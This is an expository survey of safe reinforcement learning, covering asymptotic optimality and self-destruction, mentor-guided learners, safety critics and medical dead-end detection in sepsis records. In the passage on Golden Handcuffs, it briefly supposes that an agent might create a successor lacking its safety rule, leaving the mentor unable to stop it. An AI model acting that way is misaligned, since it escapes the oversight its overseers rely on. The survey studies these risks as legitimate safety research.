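Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that one common guarantee about reward is incompatible with survival in a dangerous world. Their environments are much more general than MDPs. The next observation and reward may depend on the whole history, and the environment never resets. It only has to be computable, meaning that a computer can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy.

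An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position, with probability one:

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

Here ν is the environment, π is the agent's policy, h is the history before step t, and values lie between 0 and 1. This requirement looks modest because past mistakes don't count against the agent. An agent in a trap meets it, since no policy could do better from there.

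The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven": the agent's value never approaches 1, so it never settles into near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability one, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if recognisable situations keep recurring in which some fixed course of action would cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

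#### The proof

The main step shows that an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it keeps coming across a red button but only ever presses it nine times. A second computable environment could behave exactly like the real one until the tenth press, then give the maximum reward forever. The agent has the same experience in both, so it behaves the same way. In the second, it keeps passing up an action worth 1, while the No Heaven assumption keeps its own value below 1 by some fixed amount. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any finite number of presses and, by induction, for courses of action with several steps.

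If the agent always remains able to destroy itself, some course of action does so with probability at least ε each time the agent tries it. The agent tries that course infinitely often, so it destroys itself with probability one.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the best value only on average over time. They also note that the existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without the No Heaven assumption.

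#### How much the theorem rules out

The proof assumes that the agent must be optimal in every computable environment, including those in which pressing a button for the tenth time arbitrarily gives high reward forever. An agent that treats such environments as improbable can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9, in which action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to action 1 never giving a reward.

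At the start, there is a 25% chance that action 1 already gives a reward. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from never trying it. If action 1 still gives no reward on step 100, the chance that it ever will is 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so an agent that maximises its expected reward gives up on action 1 permanently. The agent may miss a large reward and is not asymptotically optimal. But its behaviour is sensible, and if action 1 were dangerous, it would have stopped taking the risk.

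How much risk such an agent takes depends on its initial beliefs, so it has no general guarantee of safety. The agent has to try everything because it must guarantee optimal reward, so the theorem counts against learning values rather than against learning what is safe.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

A mentor is a trusted person or policy that the learner can ask what to do. Cohen and colleagues use one in an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It starts with beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy, and updates both by Bayes' rule. On most steps it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward, and on the rest it watches the mentor act. It lets the mentor act more often when it expects watching to change its beliefs more.

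With probability one, the rate at which Mentee hands control to the mentor goes to zero, and its value eventually reaches or exceeds the mentor's. The rate falls because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Once watching the mentor would teach it nothing more, it can accurately predict the reward the mentor's policy would bring, and can therefore detect if its own policy does worse.

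The mentor's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but Mentee's own actions have no such guarantee. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee may generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. The result also does not rule out an early disaster, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from whatever situation Mentee has reached.

In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose the action on about 7% of steps.

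### Delegating whenever safety is in doubt

Kosoy proves a guarantee that counts early disasters, by comparing the learner with an agent that follows the best policy from the first step. The learner has a finite list of N hypotheses. Each consists of a possible MDP and a policy that the mentor might follow in it. On every step, the learner either acts or delegates. When it delegates, the mentor acts and the learner observes the mentor's choice.

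In this setting, an action leads into a trap if it lowers the best average reward the learner can still achieve in the long run. Knowing whether an action is safe therefore gives coarse information about its value. In every state, the mentor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must take a long-run best action with probability greater than some ε.

The algorithm divides time into intervals. At the start of each, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It removes hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold η. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it takes the action, and otherwise it delegates to the mentor.

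The check keeps the learner safe as long as the true hypothesis is on the list, because an action the real mentor might take cannot lead into a trap. A low η makes it unlikely that the learner removes the true hypothesis by mistake, but it also keeps wrong hypotheses on the list for longer, so the learner delegates more often.

With η chosen to suit the discount factor γ, the bound on the average reward lost per step is proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the bound on the number of delegations to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the learner looks 100 million steps ahead instead of 10,000, the first bound falls to a tenth and the second rises only tenfold. Both bounds also grow roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so the method suits short lists of hypotheses.

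The mentor can be safe without being good at the task. In a bandit problem with ten safe arms, a mentor who pulls them at random qualifies if ε is below 0.1, although a learner that always delegated to it would get little reward. The mentor supplies the knowledge of which actions are safe, and the learner finds out which of those give the most reward. Kosoy's result therefore supports treating the two tasks differently, but safety is the one the learner cannot manage alone.

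### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the list of hypotheses and set ordinary reward aside. On each of T steps, the learner sees an input x and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) of action y is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs, and the learner's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the mentor's:

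$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here π^m is the mentor's policy. The learner never observes payoffs, because in reality we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step sets a much higher standard than averaging them. Suppose a learner makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, and each carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. Its average risk per step is 1 in 100,000, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero as T grows. They also want the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to go to zero.

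They keep one similarity assumption about the mentor's advice, called local generalisation. If the learner faces input x and copies what the mentor did at input x′, the extra risk is at most L times the distance between x and x′.

#### Keep asking, or almost certainly fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalisation, a learner's regret approaches 1 in the worst case if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor a question shrinks to zero. The learner is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

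The proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divides this range into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a risk that is zero at the edges and L/(2f) in the middle. Because the risk is zero at every edge, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about the others, and the learner can only guess in sections where it has never asked.

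Suppose L = 1, T = 1,000,000, the learner asks at most 1,000 questions and there are 10,000 sections. At least 9,000 sections contain no question, so the learner picks the wrong action on about 45% of its steps, or 450,000 times. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. With a million sections, each wrong action would carry so little risk that even a learner that always chose wrong actions would have at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

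### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The counterexample works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove a positive result for mentors whose policy belongs to a class that the learner knows and that is learnable in ordinary online prediction. In online prediction, the learner guesses the answer to each question and is then told the right one. It succeeds if the fraction of its guesses that are wrong shrinks toward zero.

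Two standard measures describe when this is possible. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs to which its policies can give every combination of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "act if x is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule returns yes for a low input and no for a higher one. The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure for cases where an opponent picks each input after seeing the learner's earlier guesses. Prediction succeeds if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated in a small region. In the counterexample, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

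The algorithm combines two rules:

- It runs Hedge, a standard prediction method that gives each candidate policy a weight and follows one at random according to the weights. Occasionally it asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
- Before taking the action that Hedge proposes, it looks for a similar input at which the mentor has already shown that action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks.

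Hedge keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. If the distance is r, copying the mentor's earlier choice adds at most L × r to the risk, so the total regret is at most L × r times the number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues choose r so that this product and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor both go to zero.

Both rules are necessary. An agent still makes a few mistakes when the class is easy to learn, and without local generalisation a single mistake could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues show that avoiding every mistake is impossible even when the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are spread out.

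Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor is therefore possible for about the same classes of policy as ordinary prediction. But the learner learns to predict the mentor without finding out which actions are dangerous. It never needs to know whether an action the mentor avoids is fatal or merely unusual.

### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets, where the learner also has to obtain reward. It compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would get from the same starting state, with each following its own path. If the learner enters a trap that the mentor avoids, the reward it loses on every later step counts against it.

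The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** Start with any prediction algorithm that sees the right answer on every step. Let it see the answer on a random k of the T steps instead. The bound on its mistakes grows by a factor of at most T/k.
2. **From prediction to avoiding catastrophe.** Add the distance check, so that the learner asks in unfamiliar states. The total extra risk is then at most L × r times the number of mistakes.
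3. **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** Leave the algorithm unchanged. Its regret in the MDP is at most T + 1 times its total extra risk.

The third reduction works because the learner never observes payoffs. Its behaviour therefore cannot depend on them, and the bound from the second step holds for every payoff function at once. Plaut and colleagues choose payoff functions that represent the probability of moving into particular sets of states. If the learner does nearly as well as the mentor on all of them, it must visit states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor, and so it earns nearly the same reward.

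Suppose states lie on a line, L is 1, and the mentor's policy comes from a class with a Littlestone dimension of 1. A predictor with constant feedback makes at most one mistake. For a million steps, the recipe sets k to about 31,600 and r to 0.001. The first reduction allows about 32 mistakes, the second limits the total extra risk to 0.032, and the third limits the loss of reward to about 32,000 out of a possible million. The learner's reward is therefore at most about 0.03 per step below the mentor's, and it asks the mentor on a little over 3% of steps.

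This is much harder when states have more dimensions, because the learner must ask many more questions before most states have a near neighbour. The table below shows, ignoring constants, how long a learner must run before the bounds allow it to ask on only 10% of its steps.

| Dimensions of the input or state | Steps, 2024 algorithm | Steps, 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10,000 |
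| 2 | 10 billion | 1 million |
| 10 | 10⁴² | 10²² |

These are upper bounds, and a learner that began with recorded examples of the mentor's behaviour might need far fewer questions. But with ten dimensions the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as only barely sublinear in that case and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which nobody yet knows how to build.

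### Without a mentor

A mentor may not be available, so Liaw and Plaut instead let the learner safely do nothing. In each round, the learner sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The learner knows that committing is worthwhile for familiar inputs and that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance from them.

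If the average distance of the inputs is infinite, an algorithm that always commits in the first round has an infinite expected loss for some rewards. Caution solves this problem unless every input is unfamiliar. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, L is 1 and every input lies at a distance of 1,000. The reward for committing might always be 1 or always be −999. A learner that never commits loses 1,000 in the first case, and one that commits even once loses at least 999 in the second. Averaged over the two cases, every learner loses about 500 or more.

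Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm whose average loss per round goes to zero when inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution. The algorithm commits only within a trusted distance of familiar inputs, and stops committing in regions where the data show harm.

If doing nothing is safe, a learner can stay safe without learning anything, and all the risk comes from finding out when acting would earn more reward. In Kosoy's two environments the learner has no safe default, so without help it cannot learn which actions are safe or how valuable they are.

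### What the mentor has to know

The guarantees ask different things of the mentor, and each learner also starts with some knowledge of its own.

| Method | What the mentor must do | What the learner must have in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Never cause the feared outcome while exploring | Beliefs that give some probability to the true environment and the mentor's true policy |
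| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take a long-run best action | A short list of hypotheses that includes the truth |
| Plaut and colleagues, catastrophe only | Be as safe as the learner needs to be | The class of possible mentor policies, and a way to measure distance |
| Plaut and colleagues, with reward | Be as safe and as successful as the learner needs to be | The same |

None of these mentors has to explain anything or estimate a probability. Unlike the owner who labels actions for SABRE, they don't have to judge actions they would never take. Cohen and colleagues see this as an advantage in complicated environments, where a person may never carry out a long, dangerous sequence of actions but would not recognise the danger if asked.

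The mentor has to remain safe in situations that the learner has created. An experienced pilot who takes over at 30,000 feet can fly the plane, but may be unable to save it if the autopilot hands over in a steep dive near the ground. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) raises this problem for an agent that gives way to a mentor when an internal rule triggers. Its safety guarantee requires that the mentors never cause the bad event, even though each mentor starts from whatever situation other policies have left. The agent might also create a successor without the same rule, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

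## Large state spaces: learned safety critics and value functions

As the number of states grows, a learner needs more trials to find danger or must ask a mentor more questions. Castellano and colleagues' simulated robot had only three state variables but needed a table of 28,224 entries. A drone with ten state variables, each divided into 20 levels, has about 10¹³ states and will never visit most of them. The learner therefore needs a function, usually a neural network, that generalises from visited states to similar ones. Researchers call this function a safety critic if it predicts whether an action will lead to damage, or how likely damage is.

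In a table, marking a state-action pair as unsafe changes only that pair's entry, and the proof that every mark is correct depends on this. Training a network on one unsafe example also changes its output for similar states, so the network may mark a safe action as unsafe or lose a correct mark. Whether safety is still easier to learn than value depends partly on what happens to these errors.

### A value function without a discount

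In 2024, Castellano and colleagues studied safety critics for systems with continuous states, a finite number of actions and no randomness. Their function b*(s, a) equals 1 if the action is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. It satisfies its own Bellman equation:

$$b^*(s,a) = i(s) + \big(1-i(s)\big)\min_{a'} b^*(s',a')$$

Here i(s) is 1 if s is a damaging state, and s′ is the next state. An action is therefore unsafe if the current state is damaging or if every action in the next state is unsafe. This equation, like the one for the barrier function, has no discount factor.

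With a discount factor γ below 1, the update for action values is a contraction. If two sets of estimates differ by at most 10, they differ by at most 10γ after one update of every entry. Repeating the update therefore leads to the same answer from any starting point, and early mistakes fade. The safety update has no γ, so a mistake can persist, and its equation can have several solutions.

Suppose a system has two states, x and y, and neither is damaging. The only action in x leads to y, and the only action in y leads back to x, so both actions are safe. The equation requires only that b(x) = b(y). Marking both actions safe satisfies it, but so does marking both unsafe, because each action leads to a state whose only action is also marked unsafe. If the update included γ = 0.9, the equation would require b(x) = 0.9b(y) and b(y) = 0.9b(x), so both values would have to be zero. If both values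 started at one, 44 updates would bring them below 0.01.

Starting with every action marked safe keeps a table from reaching the wrong solution, but it doesn't protect a network. If training on a real crash also raises the network's output at x, the update can copy this false unsafe mark to y and back again, and no later experience in the loop will remove it.

### Every solution but one marks out a safe set

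Castellano and colleagues prove that the wrong solutions are mostly harmless. Every solution except the one that marks everything unsafe defines a set of states in which it marks at least one action safe. A learner that starts in this set and takes only actions marked safe stays there forever without damage. No action leads into the set from a harmless state outside it.

Both parts follow from the equation. If an action has value 0, both terms on the right must be 0, so the present state is harmless and the next state also has an action with value 0. The same argument applies there and at every later step. If a harmless state outside the set had an action leading into it, the equation would give that action value 0, and the state would already belong to the set.

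With two separate copies of the loop, the equation has four solutions. One correctly marks both loops safe. Two mark only one loop safe, so a learner relying on either would avoid some safe states but never suffer damage. The fourth marks everything unsafe and leaves the learner with no permitted action.

A yes-or-no function that satisfies the safety equation exactly is fully safe, even if it isn't the best solution. A slightly wrong estimate of action values has no similar guarantee. But the theorem for yes-or-no functions requires the equation to hold in every state, and a training program can check it only in the states it has sampled. The theorem also doesn't cover random transitions.

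### Training a classifier on the pendulum

The theorem doesn't explain how to avoid the solution that marks everything unsafe. Castellano and colleagues do this with examples that they know in advance to be safe, such as states close to a balanced position or recordings of a policy they trust. They train a network to classify state-action pairs in a repeated cycle:

1. The learner runs episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network classifies as safe.
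2. The program computes a label for each recorded step from the right-hand side of the equation, using the network's own predictions for the next state. It adds a step to the training data only if its label is at least ½, which means unsafe.
3. The network trains until it classifies all the examples correctly.
4. The program recomputes the labels, because the network has changed, and trains again until the labels and predictions agree.

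The only examples labelled safe are therefore the ones that people supplied. Without them, a network could fit the data perfectly by labelling everything unsafe. Castellano and colleagues report that adding these examples helped prevent this in practice.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. The state is the pendulum's angle and speed, and the learner chooses among five torque levels. Episodes started from safe states and lasted at most 200 steps. They compared the method with a well-known critic that learns from the distance to the unsafe region, with a discount factor of 0.9999, and treats an action as safe if its value exceeds a threshold.

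In five training runs of each method, the classifier had fewer failures during training, and its final policy was almost perfectly safe. The discounted critic was perfectly safe only with high thresholds, which left the learner few actions to choose from. Discounting alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since with γ = 0.9999 an event 200 steps away keeps 98% of its weight. The methods also differed in their training signal, exploration method and use of examples known to be safe. The pendulum has only two state variables, so the test is weak evidence about larger problems, where a table is impossible.

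### Keeping the discount and adding a threshold

Most safety critics keep a discount factor so that the update contracts, then use a threshold to separate safe from unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) shows when this works for dead-ends, which are states from which failure is unavoidable. If every failure costs 1 and always follows within H steps of entering a dead-end, the lowest achievable discounted cost is 0 in a safe state and at least γᴴ⁻¹ in a dead-end, so any threshold between these values separates them.

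With γ = 0.99, the dead-end value can be as low as 0.05 when H = 300 and 0.00004 when H = 1,000, which is far below the errors of a typical network. The designers therefore need to know a limit on the lag and choose a discount factor that suits it. In a random environment, some states also carry a small risk that no policy can remove. A discounted critic may give the same value to an unlikely failure soon and a certain failure much later.

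The critic's risk estimates also depend on which policy the agent is assumed to follow. Recovery RL, an earlier method, estimates a state's risk under the policy that performs the task. A car near a wall then counts as unsafe if that policy would hit the wall, even if the car could still brake. The 2023 method estimates risk under the safest available policy, which gives the learner more room to explore.

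Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, remove the need for a limit on the lag by making the penalty grow with time. The learner gets a reward between 0 and 1 on each step outside the damaging region, with higher rewards further from danger. If it enters the region on step t, it pays

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^{t}(1-\gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a crash on step 500 is about 15,200, which is exactly 100 when discounted to the start. The discounted rewards collected before the crash add up to at most 99.3, so the total return is negative. A fixed penalty of 100 would be worth only 0.66 after discounting, and 500 high-reward steps followed by a crash would have a higher return than a long, safe run close to the edge.

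The optimal value is therefore positive in every safe state, negative in every state from which a crash is unavoidable, and a fixed negative number in the damaging region itself. A filter uses the action proposed by a separate task policy if that action's value is above 0, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. Sue and colleagues prove that, with exact values, this filter never leaves the safe states. However, they stop the rewards at a maximum episode length because the penalty would otherwise grow without limit, so a crash that can happen only after that length does not affect the values.

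The values can also be very close to zero. In the example, a state 500 steps from an unavoidable crash may have a value of −0.66, and one 1,000 steps away, −0.004. A small error can then make a doomed state look safe. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold for imperfect values, and they raise the threshold to compensate.

In a simulated task, a car had to reach a goal on the other side of a circular obstacle. Without the filter, the car stayed safe in 1.7% of episodes and had an average return of 46. With the filter, it stayed safe in every episode, but its average return was 7, still higher than those of the two other methods that were always safe. The threshold, found by trial and error, was 67 instead of the theoretical 0. In a test on a real soft robotic limb, which had to stay within 30° of vertical, the threshold had to be 90 because the simulator used for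 training was wrong by about 15° on average. The limb stayed within its limit, but the filter was very conservative.

### Using the network only to find a way back

A critic's errors do less harm if the safety guarantee doesn't depend on the critic. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use a learned value function only to train a backup policy, which steers the system back to a small base set where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. The value is βᴺ if the policy reaches the base set safely in N steps and 0 if it doesn't, with β between 0 and 1. The method never compares this value with a threshold, so discounting does no harm and only encourages the policy to return quickly.

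Safety comes from a separate check similar to the one in the recovery-based shield, but here a program simulates the backup policy with the known equations of motion instead of a learned model. The program then replaces the proposed action with the closest one that still allows a safe return to the base set within a fixed time. A badly trained backup policy would pass the check in fewer states, but the states where it passed would still be safe.

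Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle keeping to a lane and on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that went above its 3-metre height limit, so following the path exactly would break the limit. They trained each method ten times and tested each trained version on 1,000 episodes.

| Method on the quadrotor task | Safe episodes | Typical position error |
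|---|---|---|
| Small penalty for violations | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Large penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Limit on expected cost (CPO) | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Safety check with a hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Safety check with the learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 m |

The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, and this allowed closer tracking of the loop. But when Yun and colleagues removed the safety check from the finished policy, none of its episodes was safe, because it had learned to fly with the check in place and hadn't learned to stay below the ceiling by itself.

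The method is given exact equations of motion and a certified base set, which let it scale to ten state variables. Its success therefore doesn't show that a network can learn from experience alone which actions are safe.

### Judging recorded actions instead of estimating their value

None of the experiments above compares how much data a network needs to classify actions as safe with how much it needs to estimate their values, which would directly test whether safety is easier to learn. Research on learning from recorded data provides some indirect evidence, because the learner has to do as well as it can with a fixed amount of data.

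This research usually defines unsafe actions differently. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) defines an action as catastrophic if even the best policy could no longer succeed after it, and feasible otherwise. An action with a 1% chance of unavoidable failure is therefore feasible, even though it is unsafe in the strict sense. The two definitions agree when there is no randomness and success means avoiding damage.

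Irpan and colleagues consider tasks that end in success or failure, with a reward of 1 or 0. They show that a policy's success rate is at least

$$1 - T(\varepsilon + c)$$

where T is the number of steps, ε is the average chance per step that the policy makes its first catastrophic choice, and c is the largest chance that bad luck turns a feasible action into a hopeless state. With 20 steps, ε = 0.01 and no bad luck, the success rate is at least 80%. With c = 0.05, the bound is −20% and says nothing.

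Recorded data don't label each action as feasible or not. If an episode succeeded, every action in it was feasible, but a failed episode doesn't show which action caused the failure. Irpan and colleagues therefore treat the actions from successful episodes as positive examples and all others as unlabelled. They score a network by the share of positive examples it values above a threshold, minus the share of all examples it values above that threshold. A second, "soft" score compares the average values of the two groups instead.

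They used the scores to predict which of several trained networks would perform best, and compared the scores with three standard measures of how accurately a network estimates values. The table gives R², the share of the variation in actual performance that a straight-line fit to each score explains.

| Task | Best of three measures of value accuracy | Classification score | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
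| Pong, a video game | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Simulated robot grasping, familiar objects | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Simulated robot grasping, new objects | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Real robot grasping | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

In the real grasping task, 15 networks had success rates from 17% to 91%, and the classification scores ranked them well using 4,000 recorded episodes. A network can choose the right actions even if its value estimates are wrong. For example, doubling every value changes no decision. In simulated grasping, however, one measure of value accuracy did better than both classification scores. All the scores did poorly in a small test environment that often replaced the policy's action with a random one.

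These results support the claim that testing whether a network separates promising actions from hopeless ones can predict its performance better than checking the accuracy of its values. They don't show that this separation is easier to learn than values, because the networks were still trained to estimate values by ordinary Q-learning and needed as much data as that takes.

### Medical dead-ends

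In intensive care, a reinforcement learner can learn only from records of the treatments doctors chose. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, argue that such records can show which treatments to avoid even if they are too limited to show which is best. The researchers call a patient's state a dead-end if the patient will die whatever the doctors do.

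"Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments" trains two networks without a discount factor. One gets a reward of −1 when a patient dies, so its optimal value, with the sign reversed, is the lowest achievable probability of death after a treatment. The other gets +1 when a patient recovers, and the method uses it to confirm the first. If a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or immediate death, the policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

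Fatemi and colleagues call learning what to avoid an "exponentially smaller problem" than learning the best treatment. Every state that follows a dead-end is also a dead-end or a death, so the learner can work out the values of dead-ends without knowing the values of any other states. It doesn't have to evaluate all the other courses of treatment a patient could have followed, and the number of these grows exponentially with their length.

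The comparison is too favourable to safety, because a learner with a table can also find the best treatment without evaluating each course separately. The Bellman equation combines the courses, and with a simulator and discounting, the number of samples grows only in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. The argument also assumes a table that initially marks every treatment as fatal, which Fatemi and colleagues say may increase false alarms. They warn that one of the argument's conditions may fail for neural networks.

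Their theorem guarantees that some threshold separates dead-ends from all other states, but that threshold may be extremely close to a 100% risk of death. If a state offers a one-in-a-million chance of recovery, the method must distinguish a 99.9999% risk from a 100% risk. Certifying safety without knowing p_min poses the same problem, except that the rare event there is damage rather than rescue.

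#### Results from hospital records

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died, and trained on three quarters of the patients. Their 25 treatment options combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. They raised a red flag when the estimated risk of death reached 25% and the second network's estimate of the chance of recovery was 75% or less. They judged each state by the median estimate over all 25 treatments instead of the best one, because the networks' estimates for rarely used treatments could be badly wrong.

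Among patients who died, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours before death, it identified 2.7% of these patients as being in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The test group had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, so the 48-hour rates would correspond to about 8 correct warnings and 5 false ones if every patient's record were at least that long. Red flags lasting more than eight hours were much more specific, appearing in 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of the survivors.

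The flags therefore help predict who will die, but the study can't show that another treatment would have saved anyone. The same networks produced the estimate that better treatments were available, and doctors may have given aggressive treatment because the patient was already dying. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to assess its advice.

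Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method by estimating the whole distribution of each treatment's outcomes and judging the treatment by its worst cases, such as the average of the worst 10%. They also added a penalty that lowers the values of treatments missing from the records. On 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer database, they measured how well each version separated patients who died from survivors, using the AUC, a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

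| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original method | 0.66 |
| With the penalty only | 0.77 |
| With outcome distributions only | 0.77 |
| With both | 0.79 |

If the estimates were exact, looking at the worst 10% of outcomes would add no information, because each patient either dies or survives. A treatment with a 3% risk of death would score 30%, and any treatment with a risk of 10% or more would score 100%, so the order of the treatments would never reverse. The improvement therefore probably comes from networks that learn more accurate estimates from limited data. The new method also raised warnings about 10 hours earlier on average, but it did so for survivors too. Killian and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept that needs validation before use in real settings.

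Later research has also returned to combining reward with explicit limits. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) models sepsis treatment as an MDP with constraints on both the treatments and the patient's condition. Earlier systems rewarded improvements in the SOFA score, a summary of organ function, but a policy that improves the score overall can still take a patient through dangerous states.
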